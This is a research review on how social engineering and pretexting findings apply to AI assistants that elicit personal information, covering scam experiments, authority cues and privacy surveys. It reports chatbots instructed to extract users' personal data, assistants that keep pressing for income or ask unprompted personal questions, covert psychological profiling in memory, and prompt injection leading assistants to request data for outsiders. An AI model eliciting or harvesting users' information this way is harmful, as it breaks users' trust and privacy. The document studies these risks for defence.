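# What social engineering and pretexting research predicts about information elicitation by AI assistants

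## Who is asking, and how disclosure is measured

Social engineering is getting a person to disclose information or grant access through deception or influence, without a technical break-in. For example, a phone caller might claim to work in a bank's fraud department and ask for a passcode. The caller relies on a pretext, an invented identity and situation that make the request look justified. Elicitation is a wider term for drawing information out of a person through conversation, whether or not the person notices the aim. It needs no false identity; a doctor taking a medical history does it openly. In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 made it an offence to obtain customers' financial records by false pretences. The Federal Trade Commission's *The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* calls this pretexting, and the U.S. Code sets a penalty of up to five years in prison.

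Researchers study social engineering by staging attacks on unsuspecting people. In one experiment, a stranger visited employees in their offices and asked for their electronic keys, and 59% of those without prior training handed them over. The researcher who ran the experiment describes it in an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Researchers in this field call the stranger the requester and the employee the target.

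People now also answer questions from trusted assistants, meaning AI systems that they chose to consult and expect to act on their behalf. These assistants often have a good reason to ask. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes assistants that have begun to ask users clarifying questions before recommending anything, because the missing context helps them give a better answer. The experiments on fraud mostly involve human strangers, so it is uncertain whether the effects they measured also hold when an AI assistant asks.

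### Four possible sources of a question

When an assistant asks about a user's income, the question doesn't show who wants the answer. The operator, the company or person who deploys the assistant and writes its standing instructions, may have told it to collect personal data. Experiments strongly suggest that such instructions can work. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with different instructions. The chatbots told to collect personal information obtained significantly more of it than the others, which seldom asked. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller trial, with 84 participants, in which chatbots pursued specific items of information.

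It is much less clear how often operators do this outside the laboratory. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covered 119,274 custom versions of ChatGPT and 4,592 of the add-ons that connect them to outside services. Nearly half of the add-ons collected five or more items of data, some collected passwords, which OpenAI's rules prohibited, and only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected. These figures are two years old and describe data that passed through the add-ons, so they do not establish that any chatbot steered a conversation to get it.

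An honest assistant may also ask for information on an outsider's behalf because a web page or email it read contained instructions planted for it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection and have demonstrated it on working systems.

Commercial design is harder to identify as a source, because doing so requires a standard for how much asking is too much. The usual standard is data minimisation, which *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) defines as limiting the collection of personal information to what a specified purpose requires. In a case from *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a student offered to share emails so that a chatbot could classify their sentiment. The task required the text of the messages but not the senders' details. The chatbot did not point this out, and students in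 the study generally found it hard to judge which details affected the quality of an answer. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) argues that developers' need for training data gives them an incentive to collect as much as possible from their own customers, which is a reason to leave such requests open-ended.

There is some evidence of over-asking in practice. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) coded 482 reported incidents involving chatbots or language models. Based on these reports, they added a category for assistants that ask personal questions unprompted, for instance about relationships or mental health, and another for profiling users through dialogue. Incident reports cannot show how often this happens, and they seldom show the motive.

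For *Harvesting or helping?* (2026), Surfshark, which sells privacy software, simulated requests for help with a tax return. When the simulated user withheld personal details, ChatGPT kept asking for the user's job and income over several turns, while Gemini continued with example figures or a guide to doing the sums at home. A refund estimate depends on income, so ChatGPT's first request was reasonable. Its repeated requests are harder to defend, since Gemini managed without an answer. However, Surfshark analysed only the first run of each prompt, and the same prompt can produce different behaviour on the next run.

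Finally, a model might seek information to pursue an aim that neither the operator nor the developer gave it. This remains hypothetical for models eliciting personal information from users. Shi and colleagues explicitly decline to ascribe intent to the model and attribute the manipulation to design choices and training. Some of the behaviour they catalogue may be an unplanned by-product of training, but that would not mean the model has a use for the information.

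An investigator can rarely distinguish these sources using a transcript alone. They would also need the operator's instructions, the documents the assistant read, and some knowledge of how the same model behaves without either.

### How an assistant differs from a fraudulent caller

A cold caller has to give a reason for calling. In another experiment that CREST describes, the caller warned employees that their computers were in danger, and 40% of those without training then installed the software the caller recommended. An assistant doesn't need a reason for making contact, because the user started the conversation and wants something from it. A personal question therefore seems like a step towards the answer. *Is That Clear?* also raises the possibility that completing a round of clarifying questions leaves users feeling understood, and that this feeling affects how much they rely on what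 comes next.

The assistant's identity is also usually real. Standard advice on phone fraud is to hang up and ring the bank's published number, but a person who opens ChatGPT has reached ChatGPT, so checking would only confirm it. The uncertainty is about where the user's words go afterwards. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, audited the websites of 42 chatbot platforms and found that 21 leaked conversation titles to third-party trackers and nine leaked users' prompts word for word. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared five major services and argues that people confide in chatbots as they might in a professional, although the providers offer nothing resembling professional secrecy.

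Private disclosures seem to be more common in longer conversations with an assistant. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, analysed 100,342 conversations that users had shared through public links, and found private disclosures in about 8% of them. The rate was 2.5 times higher in conversations above 15,000 characters than in short ones, partly because more text offers more chances to disclose something. More strikingly, 60% of the disclosures in longer conversations fell in the final quarter. The researchers suggest that users become less cautious as they go on, though tasks may also call for more specific details towards the end. People who share chats by link are an unusual group, so these findings may not apply to other users.

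An AI assistant can keep notes on a user by default, while a human caller may or may not keep them between calls. InternetUA's *Невидиме стеження у чатах* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on a study from the ACM Web Conference, covers 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 65 users in the European Union. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 52% contained psychological observations about the user. An assistant can therefore base a later question on something the user said long before and has forgotten.

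Assistants can also adapt their questions to the person. Zhang and colleagues built a chatbot that estimated from the conversation how willing and able a user was to disclose, and changed its approach accordingly. A skilled fraudster does this too, but only in one conversation at a time, while a single assistant design operates in all of its conversations at once. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*).

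Some differences put the assistant at a disadvantage as a requester. A caller can use urgency and the awkwardness of hanging up on someone, but a written chat stays on the screen, and the user can close it or think for an hour before replying. Findings that depend on time pressure or embarrassment may therefore transfer poorly to written chats.

### How comfortable users are with disclosure

How comfortable people say they are sharing personal information with chatbots depends a good deal on how they are asked. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) asked 267 US chatbot users how comfortable they were sharing personal information with chatbots in general. The mean was 2.18 on a scale from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 5 (very comfortable), with about 61% choosing one of the two uncomfortable options and about 20% one of the two comfortable ones. The share who were uncomfortable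 varied widely by type of information, from 95% for a credit card number and 70% for medical information to 29% for income and 11% for education. The researchers recruited through social media and personal networks, and their sample is young and highly educated.

A survey about a specific use found more comfort with disclosure. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a nationally representative Pew survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. It found that 34% use chatbots for health. Of these, 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. The two surveys don't really conflict, because Pew put the question to people who already consult chatbots about their health, and its scale has no neutral point.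 But the comparison suggests that people's general reluctance to disclose is a poor predictor of what they will accept once they have a purpose in mind.

Some users are drawn to chatbots partly because no human is listening. In the Pew survey, 18% of all adults said they use chatbots to get health information that they are uncomfortable talking about. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,944 US adults, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something that they withheld from people close to them. DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* (2026) reports that 53% of people in the same survey did not know, or were not sure, that companies use conversations for training. DuckDuckGo sells a more private alternative and did not weight its results, so these numbers deserve less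 confidence than Pew's.

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, used contextual integrity, the view that an information flow is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information. A patient can therefore willingly tell a doctor about an illness and still object when the doctor tells an advertiser. Of 300 US ChatGPT users, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. The researchers interpreted this as a gap between concern and behaviour. That may be right, but someone who has told ChatGPT about an illness also has good reason to call the conversation sensitive.

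Each respondent also judged 30 short scenarios in which someone else received their conversations. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details made the sharing more acceptable. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference, which is surprising for a theory in which the recipient should matter.

### Compliance rates and effect sizes

The simplest measure of a request's success is the compliance rate, the share of targets who do what the requester asks. Comparisons between two groups usually use one of three other measures.

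An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, where the odds are the number of people who comply divided by the number who do not. In the office-key experiment, training cut compliance from 59% to 37%. The odds were 59/41, or 1.44, without training and 37/63, or 0.59, with it, which gives an odds ratio of 0.41. Trained employees were 63% as likely to comply as untrained ones (37 divided by 59), not 41% as likely, as the odds ratio might suggest. When two rates differ, the odds ratio is always farther from 1 than the ratio of the rates, and the distortion grows as compliance becomes more common.

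Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. It suits outcomes that vary by degree, such as the number of personal details in a conversation or a rating of trust. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Reviews that combine many experiments often report the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is easier to interpret when converted into compliance rates. With two groups of equal size and an average compliance rate p, the difference between the two rates is 2r√(p(1 − p)). When p is 50%, the difference equals r, so an r of 0.14 corresponds to a gap of 14 percentage points, or roughly 43% against 57%. This is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.76 and a d of about 0.28.

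Statisticians would call that a small effect. Across a million users in each group, it would mean 140,000 additional people who comply.

The conversion depends on the average compliance rate. If only 10% of people comply on average, the same r of 0.14 gives a gap of about 8 points, from 5.8% to 14.2%, and an odds ratio of nearly 2.7. Two experiments can have the same r but quite different percentage-point gaps and odds ratios, which is a reason to report the raw rates wherever they exist.

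### Clicks, intentions and true answers

Experiments define compliance differently. Many phishing studies count clicks on a link, but a target who found the message plausible enough to click may recognise the fraud on the next page and type nothing. The nearest equivalent in a chat is probably a user who replies to a personal question without answering it.

Statements of intention are even weaker evidence. In a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands that accompanied the CREST experiments, no respondents said they would install software at a cold caller's request, and 3% said they would hand a stranger their office key. In the experiments, 40% of untrained employees installed the software and 59% handed over their key. The survey and the experiments involved different people, so the gap is not a clean measure of self-deception, but it is too large to dismiss. Workman (2008), in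 *A test of interventions for security threats from social engineering*, used a more informative method, pairing a questionnaire with observed security behaviour.

Even an answer to the exact question may be false. Zhan and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had given the chatbot fake data, and checked a sample of the replies against the recruitment platform's records. Of the 41 people who admitted to faking and whose details the team could verify, 40 had given false details. Of 20 who said they had been truthful, 17 had given details that matched. Among the 40 confirmed fakers, 33 had talked to one of the two chatbot versions that users were most likely to rate as asking for too much. A raw count of disclosed items therefore overstates how much true information a blunt requester obtains.

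Counting the items a user discloses gives a hobby the same weight as a salary. A requester who wants one particular fact gains little from a user who talks freely about everything else. Targeted disclosure is therefore a more informative measure, as it records whether the user revealed that fact and whether what they said was true.

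## Pretexts and the reasons given for a request

A requester who wants a particular fact usually has to give the target a reason to supply it. On the phone, that reason has to explain who is calling, why they are calling now, and why they need the fact.

### The parts of a pretext call

In *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson break a scam call into steps. The caller first claims an identity, normally that of someone who would have ordinary business with the target, such as a bank employee or a member of the company's IT staff. The caller then describes a situation that explains the call, such as suspicious activity on an account. Next, the caller tries to change how the target feels by raising a threat or asking for help with a problem. Harris and colleagues call this step elicitation, a narrower meaning than the usual one. Finally,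 the caller makes the request, often presenting it as a way to verify the target's identity.

Each step deals with a different doubt. The identity makes it seem safe to answer and may also carry authority, which separately influences compliance. The situation makes the request seem relevant. Fear or helpfulness discourages the target from checking. Experiments tend to change identity and situation together because a story has to suit the organisation that tells it, though a researcher could in principle vary each step separately.

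### How common pretexting is

There is no good official count. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of almost $20.9 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The report has no category for pretexting, but three of its categories usually involve a false identity:

- Tech and customer support fraud: 47,794 complaints and $2.1 billion in losses.
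- Government impersonation: 32,424 complaints and $798 million.
- Business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier: 24,768 complaints and $3.0 billion.

Together these make up about 10% of complaints and 29% of losses. MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology, reports that complaints of government impersonation rose from 17,367 in 2024 and that losses roughly doubled from $406 million.

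These figures are a poor guide to pretexting as a whole. Many romance and investment frauds also begin with a false identity, as do most of the incidents in the 191,561 complaints the FBI files under phishing and spoofing. The figures include only victims who chose to complain, and losses are counted in money, not in the information people gave away.

The most useful recent source on organisations is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Among breaches that did not begin with an error or insider misuse, attackers got in by pretexting in 6%, by phishing in 16% and by exploiting software flaws in 31%.

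Verizon defines pretexting more narrowly than most researchers do. It counts an attack as phishing if the attacker sends a message and waits for the victim to act on it, and as pretexting if the attacker can respond to the victim in a live exchange. A phishing email with a false sender and an invented story also contains a pretext in the ordinary sense, but Verizon's pretexting category excludes it, so the 6% is closer to a measure of fraudulent conversations. That arguably makes it more relevant to assistants, which also obtain information through conversation.

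It is unclear whether pretexting is becoming more common. In one passage, Verizon describes pretexting's share as about the same as in the previous report, within statistical error, but in another it describes a substantial increase. The discrepancy may be because Verizon only started tracking pretexting as an entry method this year.

Verizon also describes a common attack in which the attacker creates the problem that the pretext requires. The attacker floods an employee's inbox with spam, then contacts the employee posing as the help desk and offers to fix it. An employee who checks will find that the problem is real, even though the caller's identity is false.

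### Payroll calls and tax calls

Incident data mostly leave out the people who refused, so they can't show which pretexts work best. Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, addressed this by placing automated calls to 3,000 work phones belonging to staff and faculty at Arizona State University. They randomly assigned the numbers to ten groups of 300, which heard different recorded messages or saw different caller details. Anyone who pressed 1 to continue was then asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number. Immediately afterwards, the system revealed the experiment and asked whether the message had been convincing.

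For ethical reasons, the team recorded that someone had pressed a digit but not which one. 148 people (4.9%) entered something. The researchers subtracted the 37 who later said they had not believed the call and described the remaining 111 as "possibly tricked". This count is an imperfect measure of how many people disclosed the targeted information, since some may have entered false digits without admitting it. The rates also understate how persuasive the messages were to those who heard them, because most calls reached voicemail.

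The largest difference was between the organisations the caller claimed to represent. Messages supposedly from a university payroll office possibly tricked 39 of 600 people (6.5%), compared with 3 of 600 (0.5%) for messages supposedly from the tax agency. (One of the paper's tables attributes the 39 to experiments 8 and 9, which total 52. The text correctly gives experiments 8 and 10.) The payroll messages were 13 times as successful, but Cohen's d is 0.33, which is small by convention, because both rates are low.

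That ratio probably overstates the effect of the pretext, because the payroll calls displayed the university's local area code and the tax calls in this comparison displayed Washington's. Another group received a tax call from a local number. That call possibly tricked 6 of 300 people, against 21 of 300 for a payroll call with the same voice and area code and a similar threat. The payroll call was still 3.5 times as successful, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference (a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.003).

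In their abstract, Tu and colleagues instead single out spoofed caller ID as the key factor, but their own tests only partly support this. Displaying an office name alongside the number raised the count for the payroll call from 21 to 31 of 300, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.147). Switching the tax call from a Washington number to a toll-free one raised the count from 2 to 12 of 300, which remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Caller ID may well matter, but there is stronger evidence that the claimed organisation and its story do.

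It made little difference whether the message threatened a loss or promised a reward. The threats may have tricked 23 of 600 people and the rewards 19 of 600. But all the messages were urgent, so this does not show that pressure is unimportant.

After the calls, 44 people recorded their reasons for believing or not believing the message. Most of those who rejected the tax calls said that the agency would not phone people in this way, or that they already knew about such scams. Among those who believed the payroll calls, several said they wanted to be paid or to receive the bonus. Two people rejected a payroll call because the caller did not ask for their complete social security number, as they said a real payroll office would have.

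Relevance to the target can't fully explain why the payroll calls worked, because university staff also pay tax. The tax scam was already notorious, and the payroll message addressed the recipient as an employee of the university. Any of these differences could have contributed. The name of the payroll office probably did not, because it was made up. The university's human resources department had objected to the use of its own name.

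### The item requested

Harris and colleagues used live callers and varied the item requested as well as the story. They recruited undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, told them to expect a scam call within three months, and completed calls to 186 of them. The callers posed as staff from the registrar's office, the IT office or the parking office. Each office had three emotional appeals and three items to ask for, which gave 27 scripts and about seven calls per script.

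Despite the warning, 58 students (31%) gave the caller the item. The warning's effect did not noticeably wear off, with a success rate of 30% after one to two months and 32% after two to three months.

The registrar pretext succeeded in 43.5% of calls (37 of 85), the IT pretext in 35.3% (18 of 51) and the parking pretext in 6.0% (3 of 50). Harris and colleagues think the parking calls probably did badly because only 62% of the students who received one had access to a car. That may explain some of the gap, but it can't explain most of it. Even if all three successes came from the 31 or so students with access to a car, their rate would be just under 10%.

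The offices also asked for different things, as the following table shows.

| Item requested | Office that asked | Calls | Students who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Registrar, IT | 44 | 33 (75%) |
| Postal address | Registrar | 33 | 17 (52%) |
| Computer's IP address | IT | 18 | 4 (22%) |
| Licence plate number | Parking | 16 | 3 (19%) |
| Driver's licence number | Parking | 17 | 0 |
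| Social security number | All three | 58 | 1 (2%) |

Parking callers never asked for an email address, which was the easiest item to obtain and was usually in the campus directory. They were also the only callers who asked for licence and plate numbers. Their low success rate could therefore reflect a weak story, items that students guard or can't recite from memory, or both. The social security number was the only item that all three offices requested, and almost nobody gave it to any of them, so comparing responses to that request can't separate these explanations.

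The gap between the registrar and the IT office seems to come only from the items they asked for. Both offices asked for email addresses and social security numbers, and on those calls the registrar succeeded 38% of the time (20 of 52) and the IT office 42% (14 of 33). The remaining calls were about postal and IP addresses.

Harris and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the pretext from that of the item requested using logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Relative to parking, the odds ratios were 3.0 for the registrar and 4.1 for the IT office. But this adjustment requires cases in which different offices asked for the same item, and for parking the only such cases are the social security calls. The odds ratios therefore depend heavily on the model's assumptions and deserve little weight.

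The evidence that the item requested affects compliance is much stronger. A pretext that works for one item can be almost useless for another. In the registrar and IT calls, where the stories were the same for both items, 33 of 44 students gave an email address, but only 1 of 41 gave a social security number.

The study doesn't report success rates for the different emotional appeals, so it adds little on that step. The recordings, which the team published as data for research on scam detection, show that suspicion doesn't always lead to refusal. One student asked why the caller needed the IP address but provided it later in the conversation.

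### A government agency that did not exist

A pretext can work even if the target has never heard of the organisation. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 644 people, with an average age of almost 86, from the Rush Memory and Aging Project, a long-running study of ageing in the Chicago area. The researchers invented a federal agency that supposedly looked after files connected with Social Security and Medicare benefits. They contacted participants by post, phone and, where possible, email, said there had been unusual activity on their file, and asked whether they had authorised it.

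In total, 203 people answered a call or rang the agency's number. The researchers classified 106 of them (16.4% of the full sample) as "converted", a broad category that includes people who simply spoke to the agent without expressing doubt. Of the full sample, 12% gave personal information and close to 5% (roughly 15% of those who spoke to the agent) gave the last four digits of their social security number.

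All participants received the same story, so the experiment can't show how much the pretext contributed. But Yu and colleagues note that the agent did not use the high-pressure tactics that most fraudsters would. For quite a few participants, an official-sounding explanation was apparently enough. Those who converted had the lowest awareness of scams, which is consistent with the reasons people gave for rejecting the tax calls in Arizona.

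Of the 17 participants who rang the agency themselves, 12 (71%) converted, compared with 94 of the 186 (51%) who answered a call. The groups are not really comparable, since people who rang had presumably already found the letter or email convincing. But the participants who rang are the closest match in these experiments to someone who opens a conversation with an assistant, and there is no sign that initiating contact made them more cautious.

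### Reasons that explain nothing

A well-known experiment suggests that a reason can increase compliance even if it contains no information. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people at a library photocopier and asked to go first. Some requests came with no reason, some with a real one (the requester was in a rush), and some with an empty one (the requester needed to make copies).

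When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the favour was large, the empty reason had no effect. 24% of people agreed with or without it, compared with 42% who agreed when given the real reason.

Popular accounts often mention only the small favour. That result rests on about 15 people per version, with 9 of 15 agreeing when given no reason and 14 of 15 when given the empty one. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.08, which is suggestive at best. In a partial replication, *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) found that people at a copier agreed more often when the reason was outside the requester's control than when it was a matter of preference, so they must have been paying some attention to the reason.

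Neither experiment involved personal information, and letting someone use a copier takes a minute or two, while a disclosure can have lasting consequences. Still, the results from Irvine follow a similar pattern. The callers gave much the same reason whatever the office, that they needed to verify something, and barely explained why the item would help. Three-quarters of students gave their email address, but almost none gave their social security number. I think people seldom examine the reason for a harmless question and look harder at it when the item is sensitive.

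### Why the question has to fit the setting

Contextual integrity helps to explain what people check when they do look harder. Helen Nissenbaum, the philosopher who developed the theory, describes a flow of information by five features: whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which the sender passes it on. The terms might require the recipient to keep the information confidential or use it for only one purpose. All five features have to match the norms of the setting.

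On this view, a fraudster misrepresents the recipient and the terms so that an improper flow of information looks like a normal one. A target can sometimes detect this by noticing that the requested information doesn't fit the reason given. An older adult interviewed in Hong Kong for *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults* described a caller who announced a lucky-draw prize and asked for a name and identity card number. The interviewee had not entered any draw. They pointed out that an organiser would already have the name of anyone who had entered, and asked why the caller needed the card number.

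Suppose a recipe assistant and a medication assistant both ask a user for their date of birth. The medication assistant's role is like a pharmacist's. Pharmacists routinely ask for a date of birth to make sure they have the right patient, and age affects the safe dose of many drugs. The user would probably answer on the terms that apply in a pharmacy, where the information is confidential and used for their treatment. The recipe assistant's role is more like that of a cookbook or a friend who cooks. Neither needs a date of birth to suggest a dinner, so no familiar norm covers the question, and the user has reason to wonder who wants the answer.

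An assistant can ask a question that fits the setting but requests more information than it needs. If the user only wants to know about a dose, their age in years is normally enough, so a medication assistant has no clear need for their full date of birth. Many users probably wouldn't notice the excess, because people are used to giving their date of birth in medical settings. A recipe assistant could make the same question seem to fit by offering to plan a birthday meal, although that would justify asking only for the day and month, not the year.

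How well a question fits also doesn't determine how the answer will be used. If the operator of the medication assistant sold users' dates of birth to advertisers, it would violate the terms on which they had answered, however natural the question seemed. Fit may therefore predict well whether people will disclose something but be a poor guide to whether they should.

In the survey by Tran and colleagues, the type of recipient made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against applying the theory too literally. But the respondents were judging what should happen to information they had already disclosed, not deciding whether to answer a question.

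### When the task already supplies a reason

Because users start the conversation, an assistant normally only has to justify asking for a particular piece of information. Often the task already justifies the question. Someone who asks for help with a tax return, for example, expects questions about income.

In two older studies, the requesters were who they said they were. Tu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 50 employees received calls from coworkers they knew, and 32% gave away the username and password for their personal online banking. Harris and colleagues mention another in which a professor emailed students in his own class to ask for their login details, and 41% complied, though his position may have contributed. These rates are far higher than the 1 in 58 for social security numbers at Irvine. Neither description includes a comparison with a stranger, and the information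 requested and the populations differ, so the contrast is only suggestive. The studies do indicate that people will give very sensitive information to a requester they recognise.

Personal details can also make a request more convincing. CybSafe, a company that sells security-awareness software, summarises an experiment in which employees were more likely to fall for an attack that included information specific to them. A fraudster has to research such details, whereas an assistant may already have them from earlier conversations.

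The effect of the item's sensitivity seems the most likely of this section's findings to transfer to assistants, because it was very large and does not depend on a false identity or a live phone call. The effect of fit is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker because the experiments changed several things at once. I expect the exact rates to transfer least well, since they depended so much on who answered the phone.

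It is also unclear how much an assistant gains by stating a reason for a request. If the task makes the requested information look relevant, a reason adds little to what the user already assumes, and it might draw attention to a question they would otherwise have answered without thinking. If the information looks out of place, there is more to explain, and even a weak reason might help when the information is not very sensitive.

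This suggests that **a stated reason will increase targeted disclosure by fewer percentage points when the requested item fits the assistant's task than when it does not.** To test this, researchers could randomly assign consenting participants to a medication assistant or a recipe assistant, have it ask for their date of birth with or without a one-sentence reason, and check the answers against details the participants had verified beforehand. They would first need a pilot to check that disclosure to the medication assistant was not already close to 100% without a reason, which would leave little room for an increase. The prediction would be wrong if the reason increased disclosure to the medication assistant at least as much as to the recipe assistant.

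## Authority cues

An authority cue is a sign of rank, expertise or official standing attached to a request. *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* (Bullée et al., 2018) examines 74 attack scenarios from four books by social engineers for the principles of persuasion used in each step. Authority appeared considerably more often than any other principle. But a collection of successful attacks can't show how often the same approach fails, so this is evidence of what attackers favour and only weak evidence of what works.

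### What gives a requester authority

"Authority" can mean several things. A tax agency can punish, and people may answer its questions because refusing could cost them money. A doctor has expertise, and patients answer because they assume the doctor knows which facts matter. A payroll office belongs to the target's own institution, and employees answer it as part of working there. Some requesters combine these, such as a manager, who is a colleague and can also impose penalties.

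In the experiment by Tu and colleagues, the payroll calls succeeded more often than the tax calls, which suggests that the power to punish is not always the most persuasive authority cue.

A general-purpose AI assistant has no obvious power to punish its users, though many of them credit it with expertise. An assistant provided by an employer also belongs to the user's own institution. If the operator is a bank or a benefits office, a user who doesn't answer a question might face a penalty, such as a blocked account or a delayed payment.

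### Milgram's shocks and Bickman's uniforms

Research on authority owes much to experiments that Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, began in 1961. In the first version he published, an experimenter told each of 40 men to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake. Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the highest level. In a later version, the experimenter gave the orders by telephone, and only about a fifth of participants went that far. The experimenter had scientific expertise and Yale's name but little power to punish, since participants could keep their payment whatever they did. The main criticism is that many participants may have suspected that the shocks were fake. A later analysis of Milgram's records found that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop.

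In 1974, the American psychologist Leonard Bickman published a study in which a man dressed as a guard, as a milkman or in ordinary clothes stopped pedestrians in Brooklyn and made small requests, such as asking them to pick up a paper bag. People obeyed the guard roughly twice as often as the man in ordinary clothes. In a second experiment, it made no difference whether the guard stayed to watch, so Bickman attributed the effect to the guard's apparent right to give orders rather than to fear of punishment. The study is limited because the requests took almost no effort and the pedestrians had only moments to think about them.

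Neither experiment involved personal information. They made it plausible that authority would help a fraudster obtain such information, but the field evidence is mixed.

### An office visit and two phishing simulations

The office-key experiment that CREST describes was partly a test of authority. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2015) sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their keys. The visitors followed a script, and half of them used authority to support the request, which had no statistically significant effect. The researchers had also given a randomly chosen half of the employees information about social engineering beforehand. Of these employees, 37.0% handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of the rest. (CREST reports the second figure as 59%, and adds that the benefit of the information disappeared when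 more time passed before the attack.)

Authority may still have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. With about 59 employees in each group, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 26 percentage points, which is about the size of the training effect. It had only about a 20% chance of detecting a gap of 10 points, which would still matter to anyone responsible for the building. Some of the 31 visitors were presumably also more persuasive than others, which would make an effect of the cue harder to detect.

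*Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace* (2018), a much larger study, did find that authority was associated with more clicks. It analysed nine simulated phishing emails that 62,000 public-sector employees received over six weeks. The researchers rated each email for authority and urgency, and both were associated with more clicks on the suspicious link. The number of employees makes the click rate for each email very precise, but the comparison is still between nine emails, which probably also differed in topic, timing and plausibility. If the emails with the most authority also had the most believable stories, the stories could explain the apparent effect of authority.

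In October 2017, a multinational financial organisation ran a phishing simulation that largely avoided this problem. It randomly assigned five versions of an email to 56,365 employees in 20 countries. Every version offered heavily discounted restaurant meals. The authority version came from a supposed chief officer, who said the organisation expected staff to take part. The social proof version said that many colleagues had already accepted, and the scarcity version said that places were running out. The other two versions each combined social proof with either authority or scarcity.

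| Version of the email | Employees who clicked |
|---|---|
| Social proof | 14.6% |
| Social proof and authority | 14.3% |
| Social proof and scarcity | 12.7% |
| Authority | 12.0% |
| Scarcity | 7.8% |

Authority came second of the three principles, but no group received a plain offer without any of them, so we can't tell from the simulation whether authority raised clicks at all. The closest test compares social proof alone with social proof plus authority. Each version went to about 11,000 people, so adding authority probably changed the click rate by between −1.3 and +0.6 percentage points, which is no effect for practical purposes.

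For every version, first-year employees were significantly more likely to click than other staff. The researchers suggest that new employees don't yet know how the organisation normally writes to staff. If so, a request that claims to come from inside an institution may work best on people who have just joined it.

*Social engineering and the disclosure of personal identifiable information* (van der Kleij, van 't Hoff-De Goede and colleagues, 2023) reports a population-based survey experiment that measured what personal information 2,426 people actually disclosed. The experiment found no link between persuasion by authority and disclosure, but it did find one for reciprocation, the feeling that one should return a favour.

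### Why the field studies disagree

The studies used different channels. It is awkward to refuse a stranger in one's office, whatever their rank, and most untrained employees gave up their keys. An email is much easier to ignore, and more than two-thirds of the financial organisation's staff neither clicked on theirs nor reported it. A sign of rank in an email may raise the click rate by getting the message read, without making anyone more obedient.

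The studies also measured different outcomes. The two in which people gave up something of value, a key or personal data, found no significant effect of authority. The study that found an effect counted clicks, which didn't require people to give up anything at the time. This pattern would make sense if authority leads people to consider a request but does little to make them grant it. With so few studies, though, it could easily be a coincidence.

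The wording probably mattered too. A chief officer's rank has little to do with a cheap dinner, so pressing staff to accept one would be less believable than asking them to confirm their details for an audit. The financial organisation's researchers offer another explanation, that employees have seen so many phishing emails based on authority that they recognise them. Their data give this little support. If staff had recognised the authority version as fraud more often, they should have reported it more often, but between 21.0% and 24.4% of recipients reported each of the three single-principle versions.

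People may still obey an authority who isn't physically present. Milgram's participants obeyed less by telephone, but in a hospital experiment from the 1960s, almost all the nurses who received a call from an unknown "doctor" followed the order to give a patient an overdose of an unauthorised drug. Nurses routinely take instructions from doctors by phone, while Milgram's participants had no such experience with the orders they were given. The pretext studies also showed that fit matters, and it may explain more of the difference between these two results than the strength of the authority cue does.

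### Familiar voices

A requester can also be persuasive because the target recognises them. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) reports a study of seven pairs of relatives or friends. The researchers cloned the voice of one person in each pair and used it to call the other, spoofing the first person's number. Recipients found the voice and number together highly persuasive. Participants thought the method would work particularly well in a supposed family emergency, and saw no immediate defence except a codeword agreed in advance.

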